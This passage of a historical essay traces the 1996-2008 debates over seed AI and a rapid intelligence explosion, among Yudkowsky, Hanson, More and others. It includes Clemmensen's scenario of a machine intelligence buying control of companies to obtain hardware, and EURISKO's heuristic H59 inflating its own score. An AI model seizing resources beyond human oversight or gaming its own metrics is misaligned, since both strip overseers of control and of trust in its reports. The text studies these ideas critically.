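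O'Regan replied with a more basic objection. To optimise itself, an AI needs a definition of "optimal", and he thought this had to come from outside the code. He wrote that improving your code so that you become better at improving your code had "an unfortunately circular and empty feel to it".

Yudkowsky answered on 1 July 1999 that self-improvement looks like an empty circle only when one describes the whole process at once. The AI would have modules for causal analysis, for combining parts into designs and so on, rather than a single ability called "optimising code". Each module would work on a different piece of the problem, and the AI could measure how well a module did on its piece and improve that module.

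In his example from EURISKO, applying the heuristic "examine nearby cases" to the heuristic "investigate extreme cases" produces a third, "investigate cases close to extremes". This new heuristic is specific and useful, and it isn't circular. He wrote that EURISKO had not been sterile because it was also improving its heuristics for many other problems. But he said a seed AI would not need other problems, since optimising itself would provide enough variety. Other environments would still be useful as sources of analogies, much as programmers benefit from learning languages they will never use.

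The EURISKO example supports only the more modest claim. The advice to stay close to an extreme had worked in the wargame, where EURISKO could test a fleet by having it fight. EURISKO had done much worse on its own code, where H59 had raised its own score without improving anything.

Some parts of a program have a clear internal standard. A new way of finding duplicate names is better if it gives the same answers in less time. A module for finding similarities is harder to judge. It is better if its analogies are more useful for solving problems, but someone has to choose the problems.

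Yudkowsky's later plans suggest that he came to accept much of O'Regan's point. In the *Plan*, he proposed to teach the AI that better thinking meant "better representing, predicting, and manipulating reality", a standard outside the code. By 2001 he also intended to put the AI in simple model worlds, with objects such as billiard balls, to see whether it would form useful concepts there. These worlds were close to the artificial environment O'Regan had suggested two years before.

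### Self-knowledge and the advantages over humans

Yudkowsky listed shortcuts available to anyone who was not building a seed AI, such as including parts that the program didn't understand or giving it knowledge it would have had no way to learn. For the finished Elisson, he wanted to explain everything in a form the AI could understand and change, including its low-level code, the architecture of its mind, and the reasons behind that architecture.

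Suppose Elisson found that its search for analogies was slow. It could learn from the code how the search worked, and from the architecture which other modules used the results. But it might still decide to save time by ignoring the most distant analogies. If it knew that its makers had included the search because distant analogies sometimes solve problems that nothing else can, it would see that ignoring them would remove the most valuable part.

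The AI would also have to observe its own thinking, as EURISKO did when it recorded how well its heuristics worked. Self-observation is hard to avoid in a modular mind. If the module for causes and the module for designs can examine each other, the system is already reasoning about itself.

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to outperform a human even if it had only human abilities, because it could combine them with a computer's speed. He called this the AI Advantage. In *Singularity Analysis*, he imagined merging Deep Blue with Kasparov. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and "blink out for a fraction of a second" while the machine checked a million moves. If the merger went deeper, the player would think of the dozen most plausible positions five moves ahead without examining moves one by one.

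The equivalent for programming was a mind that perceived machine instructions directly, both while writing them and while they ran. It would not need a programming language, just as people don't need to know geometry to picture a box. It could watch large stretches of a program run, so it would find errors easily.

A less obvious advantage was finer "perceptual granularity", in Yudkowsky's term. He thought that a mind with more computing power for some ability could break things down into smaller parts and form ideas about those parts. In his example, six billion people might know a trillion words between them and still be worse off than an AI that had heard only a hundred words but had worked out the concept of a letter. His only evidence for the effect in humans was his own observations, which he admitted would be difficult to prove formally without further experiments.

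The appealing picture of Kasparov linked to Deep Blue assumes that somebody has solved the problem of connecting them. By Yudkowsky's own account in 2000, Deep Blue didn't detect patterns in the positions it examined. Connecting the two would require a chess cortex, which neither of them had, to find the patterns in Deep Blue's millions of positions and turn them into something a chess player can perceive.

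### From four abilities to five levels

As Yudkowsky revised the design, he paid more attention to general intelligence. The 1998 page had the alternative title "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences". In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, he described the new version as a paper on building a general intelligence, "along with" the particular problems of an AI that modifies itself. In February 2002, he guessed that 80 per cent of the work of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into self-improvement, and 10 per cent into Friendliness, his word for keeping the AI's goals benevolent.

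If four-fifths of the work was general intelligence, self-improvement could not help the makers of a seed AI much until they had done most of what other AI researchers were trying to do. A low starting point would then lose much of its appeal.

Harvey Newstrom told the list in 2002 that he had shown the documents to AI experts at IBM, and that they had no idea what Yudkowsky was talking about because he had invented his own concepts and terms. Yudkowsky doubted that the AI community had terms for some of these things, but said he was writing a piece with references for more conventional publication. This was presumably the chapter he wrote in 2002 for a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, which was published in 2007.

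*Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) divides the mind into five levels, each building on the one below. The following table applies them to the program that looks for duplicate names.

| Level | What it consists of | In the search for duplicate names |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and data that people write directly | Codelets and the records they work on |
| Sensory modalities | Perceiving features, and imagining them | Seeing that one loop is inside the other |
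| Concepts | Categories drawn from experience that also fit new cases | "Repeated work" |
| Thoughts | Concepts combined into a structure, as words are in a sentence | "The inner loop repeats work" |
| Deliberation | A series of thoughts about a problem | Thinking of a lookup table, then testing it |

The new scheme keeps the domdule for code as a sensory modality. The old scheme gave the AI the abilities to understand and invent, but left mostly unexplained how it would get from seeing a loop to redesigning it. The new one puts concepts and thoughts between those steps, which gives a programmer at least some intermediate parts to build.

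In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained how he might build a symbol, the earlier name for a concept. GISAI is short for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, the 2001 revision. He would begin by writing the symbol "three billiard balls" by hand. It would recall an example and match the balls in it one to one with the objects in view. If they paired off with none left over, there were three. The AI should be able to use the same symbol to recognise three balls, recall a typical case and imagine three balls in a new scene.

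He would then move on to "three sets of four billiard balls", and after that to a hand-written symbol for "number". Next he would delete the symbol for "three" and put the AI in a model world where that symbol would be obviously useful, to see whether the AI could form it again without help. Finally, the AI would have to form "number" in the same way, which he expected to be extremely difficult.

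Thoughts and deliberation would develop in parallel with symbols. The AI would start with a few fixed thought structures that had blanks for symbols, and gain more until it could form descriptions at the level of a first reading book. Eventually it would need only local rules, like those of grammar, to put together any thought. Deliberation would begin with a single thought triggered by something in the AI's mental imagery. Yudkowsky guessed that he could teach the AI tic-tac-toe once it could follow one thought with another, even if it still relied on prepared structures and some hand-written symbols.

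### How deep would the self-modification go?

Goertzel, who had his own ideas about building a general AI, argued with Yudkowsky in 2002 about what counted as self-modification. He distinguished three degrees of it, using brains as an example.

The low-level machinery of learning in a human brain is fixed, but people can learn better ways to learn and to organise their knowledge, such as drawing diagrams of difficult material. Goertzel then imagined an "uber-brain" that could also insert new neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, or change how well its neurons conducted. His most radical brain could rebuild itself molecule by molecule and replace its neurons with something else. Goertzel admitted that these categories were crude and said that a mathematical treatment was possible.

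Yudkowsky classed the ordinary brain's learning as weak self-improvement, along with the growth of human culture. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brain itself stays the same. He counted both of Goertzel's other brains as strong self-improvers. He suggested that they differed because one deliberately changed the contents of its mind and the other its source code.

That doesn't fit Goertzel's examples very well. A new neurotransmitter changes how a brain works rather than what it knows, so even the uber-brain is altering something like source code. A closer software comparison might be between a program that adjusts the settings of its learning method and one that replaces the method. Yudkowsky's 1999 definition of a seed AI required the more radical kind, since the program had to be able to rewrite both its code and its architecture.

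But a seed AI would not start there. In his milestones, Yudkowsky expected three stages. First, while its makers were still working towards general intelligence, the AI would modify itself unintelligently, with heuristics improving other heuristics in the background as they had in EURISKO. Next, it would begin to use its general intelligence to work on its own design, until it could replace its makers' code with machine code of its own. Finally, its makers would program less and teach more, trying to bring its skills, especially in design, up to human level.

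### How much of this could anyone have programmed?

A competent programmer in 2001 could have written the codelets in the *Plan*'s simplified AI. Each was an ordinary function that reported one fact and that a human reader could understand immediately. Programs that warned of suspicious lines in other programs had existed since the 1970s. The proposal to simulate each line of code on a hundred chosen inputs and a thousand random ones was also specific enough to try, and Lenat had already shown that heuristics could improve heuristics.

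The hand-written symbol for three billiard balls was a little further from being achievable, but Yudkowsky had named the operations it needed. He also proposed a sensible test of whether the parts worked together: making the AI produce one "choreographed" thought. The team would choose the thought's symbols and structure in advance, then debug the system until it produced the thought. They were not allowed to write code just for the demonstration, so the resulting machinery would be general.

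The understanding and inventing were much less definite. Yudkowsky defined them by their results. Understanding a program meant connecting facts about it with goals and with the other modules, and inventing one meant getting from a goal to a design, but a programmer would still have to find a method for doing either. Programmers would also have to find methods for learning the links between modules and for forming a concept like "number" without help. For the final step to Elisson, the *Plan* says "We will add the spark of creativity" but doesn't explain how to program it.

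In 1999, Gingell told Yudkowsky that anyone who had written a program that could understand itself and improve in an open-ended way had already solved the interesting part of the problem. Yudkowsky answered, "Precisely", and said that writing such a program was the entire problem of seed AI. He thought that other researchers worked on simplified models and single pieces of the problem because they wanted systems that a small team could build in a year, and that he, unlike them, had faced up to how complex a mind would have to be.

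Yudkowsky acknowledged that much of the design was missing. He wrote in the *Plan* that even the simplified AI was "simply an idea", which would take him at least another month of thought to turn into a design. His milestones left out how the AI would form and retrieve memories, and how it would tell what was true from what it was only imagining or wanted to bring about. They also left out the sensory modalities, including the codic cortex, on which the AI's understanding of itself was supposed to rest. In February 2002 he had about 250 kilobytes of design notes with a growing outline of subsystems, but he had yet to finish the outline, try it on worked examples or derive milestones from it.

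## Why did its proponents expect a rapid rise?

In September 1998, when the design was still unfinished, Yudkowsky told the list that he could build an AI of transhuman scientific ability within five years if he had a computer as powerful as the human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity "between one hour and one year later".

People in this debate called the rise from roughly human-level to far greater machine intelligence a take-off, and a fast one a hard take-off. In a post that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include in their selection from Hanson's debate, Vinge said that betting on the question was foolish, then ranked a very hard take-off first among the possible outcomes. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage such complex software. Another list member, Dan Clemmensen, called his own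 near-instant version the "spike", which one person or a few could set off. He contrasted it with the "swell" that the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg expected, in which much of the research community would take part and the transition might last a decade.

### The doubling series of 1996

The earliest version of Yudkowsky's argument, in his 1996 web essay "Staring into the Singularity", was about speed alone. Its opening lines, which Papworth (2005) copied onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, start from the familiar trend that computing speed doubles every two years. Yudkowsky then changed "years" to "years of work", and finally to "subjective years", meaning years as the researchers experience them. A computer that thinks twice as fast as a person gets through two subjective years of research in one calendar year.

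Hanson quoted the main passage at length in another of the posts that Finney and colleagues reprint. It begins when computers match people, around 2035 on the trend of the time, and take over the work of making computers faster. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

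The doublings together never take more than four years, however many there are, so computing speed would become infinite by the end of the fourth year. Solomonoff's 1985 model reached its "infinity point" in a similar way. Yudkowsky called his own version pessimistic because the computers in it became faster but not better at thinking.

The doubling times add up to four years only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought and nothing except thought takes time. Suppose instead, in an example that is not in the essay, that every new generation of chips also spends six months in a factory, no matter how fast its designers think. The doublings then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, nine months and so on, approaching six months but never falling below it. Computing speed would eventually quadruple every year, but it would never become infinite.

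Some list members doubted the starting trend. Eugene Leitl replied in November 1996 that computing was already reaching saturation, because the speed at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. Damien Sullivan pointed out that the loop already existed, because engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. He doubted that they could have built current chips without the earlier ones. He expected the process to keep producing exponential growth and saw no reason for it to become explosive.

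Yudkowsky said he meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He saw no justification for continuing the doublings forever, or for assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. He still thought the series supported a minimal conclusion, that once machines affect the speed of research, the historical rate of human progress is no longer a guide to future progress. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much faster the new rate would be.

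### Power, efficiency and intelligence

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky replaced speed with three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing capacity available to the AI, and efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power. The lookup table for duplicate names increased efficiency because it freed capacity on the same computer. Power and efficiency together determine intelligence, and a more intelligent AI can find more ways to make its own code efficient.

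In the short term, the AI's computing power is fixed, or at least limited to what the whole Internet can supply. It rises slowly as people build faster computers, and will rise sharply only when the AI is intelligent enough to improve the hardware itself, for instance by designing better circuits. Until then, the AI has to improve by using its computing power more efficiently.

Whether the AI's intelligence keeps growing depends on the size of the gains. Yudkowsky considered the slope de/di, the extra efficiency that comes from a small increase in intelligence. When the slope is close to zero, a smarter AI finds hardly anything more to improve and reaches a bottleneck. At what he called the Transcend Point, every increase in intelligence leads to another at least as large, or large enough to "sustain the reaction". The Singularity Point comes later, when the AI also increases its own power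 by building better hardware. He listed three opinions on what would happen next: the reaction continues for ever, reaches infinity in a finite time, or dies out unimaginably far above human intelligence.

The slope de/di covers half of the loop, and the other half is how much intelligence the AI gains from additional efficiency or power. Computer chess offers some evidence about this second half. CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, has published a graph of the best programs' Elo ratings since the 1980s. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above another should win 64 per cent of the time. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially.

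If intelligence behaved like an Elo rating, a seed AI would have to keep multiplying its efficiency to make steady progress. But the straight line is partly a result of the scale. Every 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds against a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed unit. The useful measure for Yudkowsky's argument would be how good the AI is at finding its next improvement, which nobody had measured in 1998.

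### The self-optimizing compiler

The simplest machine with such a loop is a compiler that improves itself. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky credited the idea to Clemmensen and made it a stage on the way to seed AI. By that stage, programmers would have taught an AI to understand programs in Flare, the language he was designing, and to translate them into machine code and back. The AI could then read and speed up any program, including its own code in memory.

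Clemmensen had explained in September 1996 why he expected rapid feedback from machines but not from people who tried to augment themselves. He argued that nobody understood the basics of human cognition, so people had no firm foundation for improving it. But engineers did understand computation, since they already designed better hardware and software, and a machine intelligence could learn to do the same.

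But an optimising compiler, as Yampolskiy pointed out, soon runs out of improvements. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the 1998 texts. Suppose the first pass makes the program 100 per cent faster, the second adds 20 per cent, the third 4 per cent, and every later gain is a fifth of the one before. The total improvement is

2 × 1.2 × 1.04 × 1.008 × … ≈ 2.5

After three passes, the program has almost all the speed it will ever have. Later passes take less than half as long as the first, but they add almost no speed. In the 1996 series, by contrast, another doubling was always available.

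Yudkowsky knew that optimisation had this limit. In the *Plan* he expected the self-optimizing stage to produce a "superbly optimized design", perhaps with some new tricks, but not a wholly new design with a new purpose. Such an AI might be brilliant at coding but unable to do scientific research.

Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, also expected optimisation to end, but he started from a much higher level, with a first machine intelligence already modestly more creative in technical matters than the most intelligent human. It would probably consist of one or more people working with software on the Internet, because people could set goals and recognise patterns while computers did the searching and calculating. It would rewrite its software until it was making the best possible use of every computer it could reach, which he thought would take a few hours at most. It would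 then need new hardware. He imagined it buying control of suitable companies and sending them designs for automated machine tools. He estimated that someone of human-level intelligence could manage this phase in between a few days and three weeks.

Both men therefore needed more than optimisation to explain a rapid rise. Clemmensen assumed more hardware, designed by an intelligence that started above human level. Yudkowsky's seed started below human level, so it had to find new kinds of improvement by itself.

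### How the growth law changes the outcome

In a reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky used the equation y′ = P(y) to distinguish a seed AI from earlier kinds of progress. The AI's rate of improvement, y′, depends on the level it has reached, y.

The equation allows for almost any path, because it doesn't specify P. A simple way to explore the possibilities, which again is not in the 1998 texts, is to assume that

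dI/dt = c · I^k

In this growth law, I is intelligence, t is time, c sets the initial pace, and k is how strongly the rate of growth depends on the intelligence already reached. If k is 1, an AI that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. If k is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If k is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time, and infinitely many fit into a finite period. The 1996 series, in which every doubling took half as long as the last, corresponds to k = 2.

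The table shows the intelligence of an AI that starts at 1, with c set to 1 per year.

| k | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | Infinite |
| 2 | Infinite | – | – |

The infinite value means only that the equation must fail at some point before then. Observers could hardly tell the first three rows apart after a year, but after ten years one gives a 36-fold improvement and another has no finite answer. Even the slowest of the three outperforms the compiler, which never exceeds about 2.5.

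Showing that a seed AI's improvements would help it make further improvements is therefore not enough to predict a rapid rise. When k is 0.5 they do help, but the percentage growth rate still falls every year. Yudkowsky had no estimate of anything like k. He said he would bet all his worldly possessions that a seed AI would not follow his own equation, which he wrote only to show that other people's analogies had the wrong form. He based his forecast on his mental model of the design, and the forecast did not involve a smooth curve.

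### Why jumps, and why architecture

Yudkowsky expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". In a post of 8 September 1998, he argued that each gain in intelligence either yields enough efficiency to keep the process going or doesn't. In the compiler example, each gain is a fifth of the last, so the process dies out, whereas gains that were each a fifth larger than the last would keep growing. Progress would be steady only if the ratio stayed close to one, and he saw no reason why it should. He thought slow improvement would come only from people adding computers or altering the code.

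This is a good argument that progress would be uneven, but it concerns the number of passes, not how long each one takes. Yudkowsky admitted that if the AI were slow enough, its sudden rise might unfold slowly enough for people to watch. If the AI had to test every redesign for a month, a runaway of 24 passes would last two years. The forecast of hours or weeks also depends on an AI being able to test a new mind design about as quickly as a programmer can test a new version of a program.

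Yudkowsky also pointed to history. He believed that AI had advanced through a few breakthroughs, and that evolution showed the same pattern. In the theory of punctuated equilibrium, species stay much the same for very long periods and then change within geologically short ones. Two days later, he cited a press release about the biologist Allen Orr, whose mathematical model suggested that adaptation involves a few mutations with large effects and many more with small ones. He treated this as support for the importance of breakthroughs, but it fits about equally well with Hanson's view that growth comes mostly from many small improvements.

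A seed AI would stay at a bottleneck until it learned something that let it resume improving itself. Yudkowsky guessed that this would be an understanding of its own architecture, which EURISKO had lacked. The AI could then reorganise its mind, or even design a better AI from scratch. This is a plausible account of why an AI might stall below human level, and it at least has a precedent in EURISKO.

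Yudkowsky went further and guessed that architecture would be the last bottleneck. Because of the AI Advantage, he considered an AI with all the human abilities to be well past human level already. He also thought human abilities were easy to extend. In his view, the brain had stopped growing because a larger one would have needed too much food, not because more neurons would have been useless. An AI would not have this problem, and its makers could give more computing power to any of its abilities that involved a search.

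These advantages would make the AI an excellent programmer. But in Yudkowsky's own theory, good coding is not enough to get past the architectural bottleneck, and it might not be enough to get past a later one either. An AI with the best human understanding of minds might write flawless code very quickly and still lack the next idea about how to organise a mind. Yudkowsky attached "no great force" to his claim that the architectural bottleneck was the last, and called it "just a guess".

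He did not label his guesses consistently, though. On 8 September he told Hanson that he was guessing both where the first bottleneck would be and that architecture was the key to it. On 10 September he posted a list of projections with a line across it that read "Begin guesses". He put the architectural bottleneck and the AI's subsequent rise to human intelligence above the line, and only the later leap far beyond human level below it.

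### Cro-Magnons and Neanderthals

Yudkowsky argued in the *Plan* that the curve would be steep around human level in particular. His evidence was what he called the historical fact that Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. He inferred that an AI close to human intelligence would suddenly become much better at programming. A self-modifying AI would use that ability on itself, so its intelligence would rise sharply just as it approached ours.

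Proponents argued that a modest difference between two kinds of brain, such as those of Neanderthals and modern humans, can lead to a very large difference in achievement. If so, a small improvement in an AI's design might also have large effects.

The comparison is weak evidence even for that. Cro-Magnons had essentially the same brains as people today, but humans only began writing programs some forty thousand years later, after slowly developing the writing, mathematics and electronics that programming required. Neanderthals and Cro-Magnons had also evolved separately for hundreds of thousands of years before modern humans spread into Europe, so the apparent jump from one to the other in the European record was largely a migration.

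The comparison between Neanderthals and Cro-Magnons is no evidence for the feedback, because neither could rewrite their brains. Yudkowsky had made this point himself in 1998, when he told Hanson that evolution had increased human intelligence but that intelligence had not then increased itself. At most, the comparison suggests that a more intelligent creature might be a much better programmer. It does not show that better programming would make an AI much more intelligent, which the feedback also requires.

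On 17 September 1998, Hanson pressed Yudkowsky to say which analogies he accepted, and Yudkowsky rejected all of them. He wrote that he was not comparing superintelligence to the rise of the Cro-Magnons and that "reasoning by analogy is worthless", including the analogies that favoured the Singularity. Yet he used the Cro-Magnon comparison again in December, and the *Plan* repeated it as a reason for the steep curve.

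Yudkowsky later made a more careful argument from human evolution, based on a long trend rather than one dramatic replacement. In *New report*, the announcement of a paper on the economics of the intelligence explosion, he interprets the growth of hominid brains as evidence that larger brains brought increasing benefits for survival and reproduction. He suggests that the benefits increased because the brain's wiring had improved, and warns against reading the fossil record as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size.

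### How much hardware?

The other uncertainty was how much computing power the AI would need. Yudkowsky thought that reaching the Transcend Point almost certainly required some minimum, but that nobody knew what it was. He also thought raw power might influence the AI's path as much as all the complexities of its architecture. In the two possibilities he described, the clumsier program rises faster.

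In one scenario, people are much worse at programming a mind than the genetic process that wires the brain. Their crude, barely conscious seed needs a hundred times the power of a human brain, perhaps a tenth of the Internet as it would be in twenty years, and still runs very slowly. But if it ever becomes as efficient as the brain, it will need only 1 per cent of the hardware to maintain its old level of intelligence. It can use the other 99 per cent immediately, without waiting for new computers.

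In the other, people program so efficiently that the AI matches human ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power. It has no waste to eliminate and no spare hardware. If it can't improve on the efficiency its makers gave it, it might stay at human level for years while the computing power available to it doubles two or three times. Yudkowsky thought it would eventually surpass human level and put the upper limit at ten years, but gave no calculation for that figure.

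He acknowledged that the AI's progress could stall in other ways. At certain levels of power, it could hit a bottleneck almost anywhere, even above human level, and might have to wait for better technology. It could try to get past the bottleneck by searching more widely and deeply, running ten times slower to get the effect of ten times the power, but he warned that this might not work if the obstacle was a deep fault in the architecture. He also thought it possible, but unlikely, that intelligence had absolute limits, and knew of no argument that it did.

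The last part of the rise depended on nanotechnology, a field in which Yudkowsky claimed no expertise. He expected that the AI would no longer be short of computing power once it could design nanotechnology and use it to manufacture computers. He took Drexler's word that this was possible and that equipment already on the market would be enough to begin. He summarised his hypothesis for Hanson as a very fast rise from about five times human intelligence to billions of times, but said that the valid reasons for believing it were accessible only to people with technical knowledge.

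By the time of the *Plan*, Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that the project would end up with an AI only as intelligent as a person. If it did, he wrote, the team would probably have to "grit our teeth", announce the AI to the public and hope for the best.

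## What did critics object, and how were they answered?

Most of the early criticism of the predicted rapid rise in AI intelligence came in September 1998, during Hanson's debate about Vinge's Singularity. Max More doubted that an AI at human level would soon get far beyond it. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should grow so differently from economies, cultures and research fields, which also improve themselves. He and Yudkowsky debated this again in 2008, and Yudkowsky returned to it in a long paper in 2013. By then they understood their disagreement much better, but they still had no measurement that could settle it.

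### Would human-level AI go any further?

More made his case in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Hanson's 1998 page of invited comments. He had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, and he accepted that they could then speed it up. But he argued that a very fast human-level mind would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning, and would have to wait for experiments and for slower colleagues. Vinge himself had pointed out that a dog that thinks very fast still can't play chess. Alexander Chislenko made a similar point about hardware on the same page. He said that if programmers could model an insect's intelligence now, computers a million times more powerful would only give them "a lot of very fast insects".

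More then asked why a human-level AI should be any good at raising its own intelligence, when human cognitive scientists had not managed to raise theirs. An AI might think faster than any one scientist, but scientists can divide the work among themselves. He wrote that faster thinking would make no major difference without "fundamentally better ideas about intelligence". Enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

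In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about AI and cognitive science and therefore had an answer. Part of his answer was the AI Advantage, which would put a machine with every human ability well past human level. He added that brains don't improve themselves. Genes produce a process that wires up the brain, and nothing the finished brain learns improves that process.

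This answers More's comparison, since a cognitive scientist with a better theory of the mind has no way to install it. It doesn't answer his point about ideas, because an AI would have to find a better theory before installing it, and fast, accurate programming might not help much with that.

Yudkowsky also conceded that there might be a universal bottleneck at the human level of intelligence, since all humans operate at roughly the same level, though this could be a coincidence. Anyone guessing where AIs would come to a halt, he wrote, "could do worse" than to guess the same place. He set the idea aside because the level at which brains stopped is poor evidence of where a self-improving system would stop.

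More also argued that even a superintelligence that arrived suddenly would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough to show much gain in productivity. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robots. Yudkowsky expected the AI to design the nanotechnology itself, so his reply to More depended on Drexler's claim that this could happen quickly.

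### Easy improvements come first

In his own comment, Hanson argued that each improvement would probably be harder than the last, because a sensible engineer starts with the easiest ones. Some people who expected an explosion, he wrote, pictured an engineer trying to make itself 1 per cent smarter, with each success making it quicker. If the next 1 per cent were no harder than the last, the steps would get shorter and shorter, and the engineer's intelligence would become infinite in a finite time.

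He gave several examples. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers become more productive with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen steadily over the last century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much more capable, yet chips kept improving at the same pace: "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

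Yudkowsky could fairly say that none of these people had been able to redesign their brains. The engineers come closest to what he had in mind, but they had used each generation of chips to design the next for decades without the process speeding up.

On 7 September, the day after the open discussion began, Hanson called timing the central issue, since most thoughtful people would accept that almost anything might happen in a billion years, but Vinge expected similar changes within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge reasoned that each new kind of mind had found a faster way to test ideas. Natural selection tests them on living animals, people test them in their heads, and computers would run the same simulations faster still. Hanson replied that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had sped up greatly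 over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress.

Finney answered that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total brainpower to matter, but that in a few decades they would make up nearly all of it (reprinted in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument. If computing power then kept growing at its current rate, it would double about every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

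Hanson also examined the series in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. If the doubling time depends on how many people there are, it should have shrunk as the world's population tripled after 1930. If it depends on how many people design hardware, doubling their number next year should halve it, and he thought nobody would expect that. He had no figures for the number of designers and asked the list for some. Yudkowsky, who had meant the series only as an illustration, did not defend the numbers.

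### Analogy or design?

Yudkowsky thought that examples from human history could not settle the matter, because nature contains no minds that improve themselves the way a seed AI would. When Hanson asked what he was reasoning from, Yudkowsky replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". Three days later, he wrote that without a specific AI to discuss, the two sides were only "battling analogies".

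Hanson answered that Yudkowsky was still using an analogy, to his own impression of how AI research had progressed. He also pointed out that the great leaps of the past had been in growth rates. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold within a few years. History therefore suggested faster growth in future but gave little support to "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky didn't see the relevance, because human intelligence had never increased itself. He was right about this difference, but it meant he had no historical example of the process he was predicting.

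Reasoning from a design is a good method if the design is complete enough. Engineers can calculate how much weight a new kind of bridge will bear before anyone builds one. But in the same post, Yudkowsky named a major gap in his design, the formation of symbols. He said he was simulating "a highly abstract system", and nobody else could repeat the simulation.

Later that month Yudkowsky asked Hanson how much of *Coding a Transhuman AI* he had read. Hanson replied, "All of it," and Yudkowsky wrote back that he was impressed and honoured. But the answer weakened Yudkowsky's position, because Hanson still couldn't find the argument for a rapid rise after reading the whole design.

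They also disagreed about whether AIs would evolve. Hanson expected AIs to have something like genes, with the more successful designs spreading. Yudkowsky said that an AI that doesn't reproduce and has no random mutations does not evolve in the biological sense. He doubted that anyone would have enough computing power to breed a thousand seed AIs before somebody had enough to build one that improved itself. Both positions were reasonable, because Yudkowsky was talking about one AI and Hanson about a population of them. Hanson had already said that growth is social and that the whole world economy improves together, but they did not yet treat this as a separate issue.

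Yudkowsky responded to Hanson on the importance of large insights by taking up his challenge to write them all down on one page. He summarized Hearsay II as replacing a hierarchy of procedures with many small ones that respond to shared data and change it. EURISKO's insight was that heuristics that apply to any domain can also improve heuristics. He added that the idea behind general relativity takes two sentences to state and years to understand, because it is one large insight into a structure made up mostly of small ones.

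That is a good defence of large insights, but it also supports much of Hanson's argument. If an insight is useful only to someone who already has the structure around it, a seed AI will need that structure too.

Hanson had hoped to avoid all this by keeping to Vinge's version of the Singularity, and on 11 September he complained that Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. Yudkowsky replied that he was interested in a real event, not an idea in Vinge's mind: "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity." Five days later Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that progress after it would be harder to understand. Hanson gave up with "O.K. Uncle" and wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but was not willing to defend them.

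By 18 September Hanson was losing patience with Yudkowsky as well. He asked whether anyone else on the list thought Yudkowsky had given a persuasive technical analysis of the timing. Yudkowsky said he could fake a graph from EURISKO's runs, past trends in computing power and the record of economic revolutions, but it would be a lie. He would not disguise his rough models in "impressive mathematical uniforms they are not entitled to wear". Hanson was right about the timing, because Yudkowsky had no quantitative case for weeks rather than decades.

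### A list of ideas to try

Hanson and Yudkowsky's best exchange came after the official two weeks had ended. In *AI big wins*, Hanson (1998) called the case for sharp jumps "muddled". He argued that positive feedback and people redesigning AI architectures had both existed for a long time, so neither was an obvious reason to expect a break with history. Yudkowsky restated his model of power, efficiency and intelligence, now assuming that an AI's gains at a fixed level of power add up to a finite amount. In this version, the AI hits a bottleneck if the total is small and achieves a breakthrough if it is large.

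Hanson translated this into equations. Let P be computing power, O how well optimised the code is, and I intelligence. If the AI spends all its time on its intelligence, then

dI/dt = C(P, O, I)

and similar functions give its progress on P and O. The forecast now depends on whether C keeps rising steeply as I increases or levels off. Hanson said that Yudkowsky had merely listed a breakthrough among the logical possibilities, and asked for an argument that it was plausible.

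Yudkowsky accepted the equations. He mistakenly sent his reply only to Hanson, then forwarded it to the list on 1 October. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Fwd: AI big wins*, claimed that for any reasonable function f, the equation y′ = f(y) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". This is wrong, since the growth law above gives curves that keep getting steeper but never explode when k is 0.5 or 1.

Yudkowsky had a better argument in the same message. He argued that technology grows exponentially while human intelligence stays constant, so if intelligence rose along with technology, growth should be faster than exponential. But Hanson's chip engineers are a problem for this argument, because their tools had been making them more capable all along. The exponential growth of computing therefore already included some of the extra help that Yudkowsky wanted to add.

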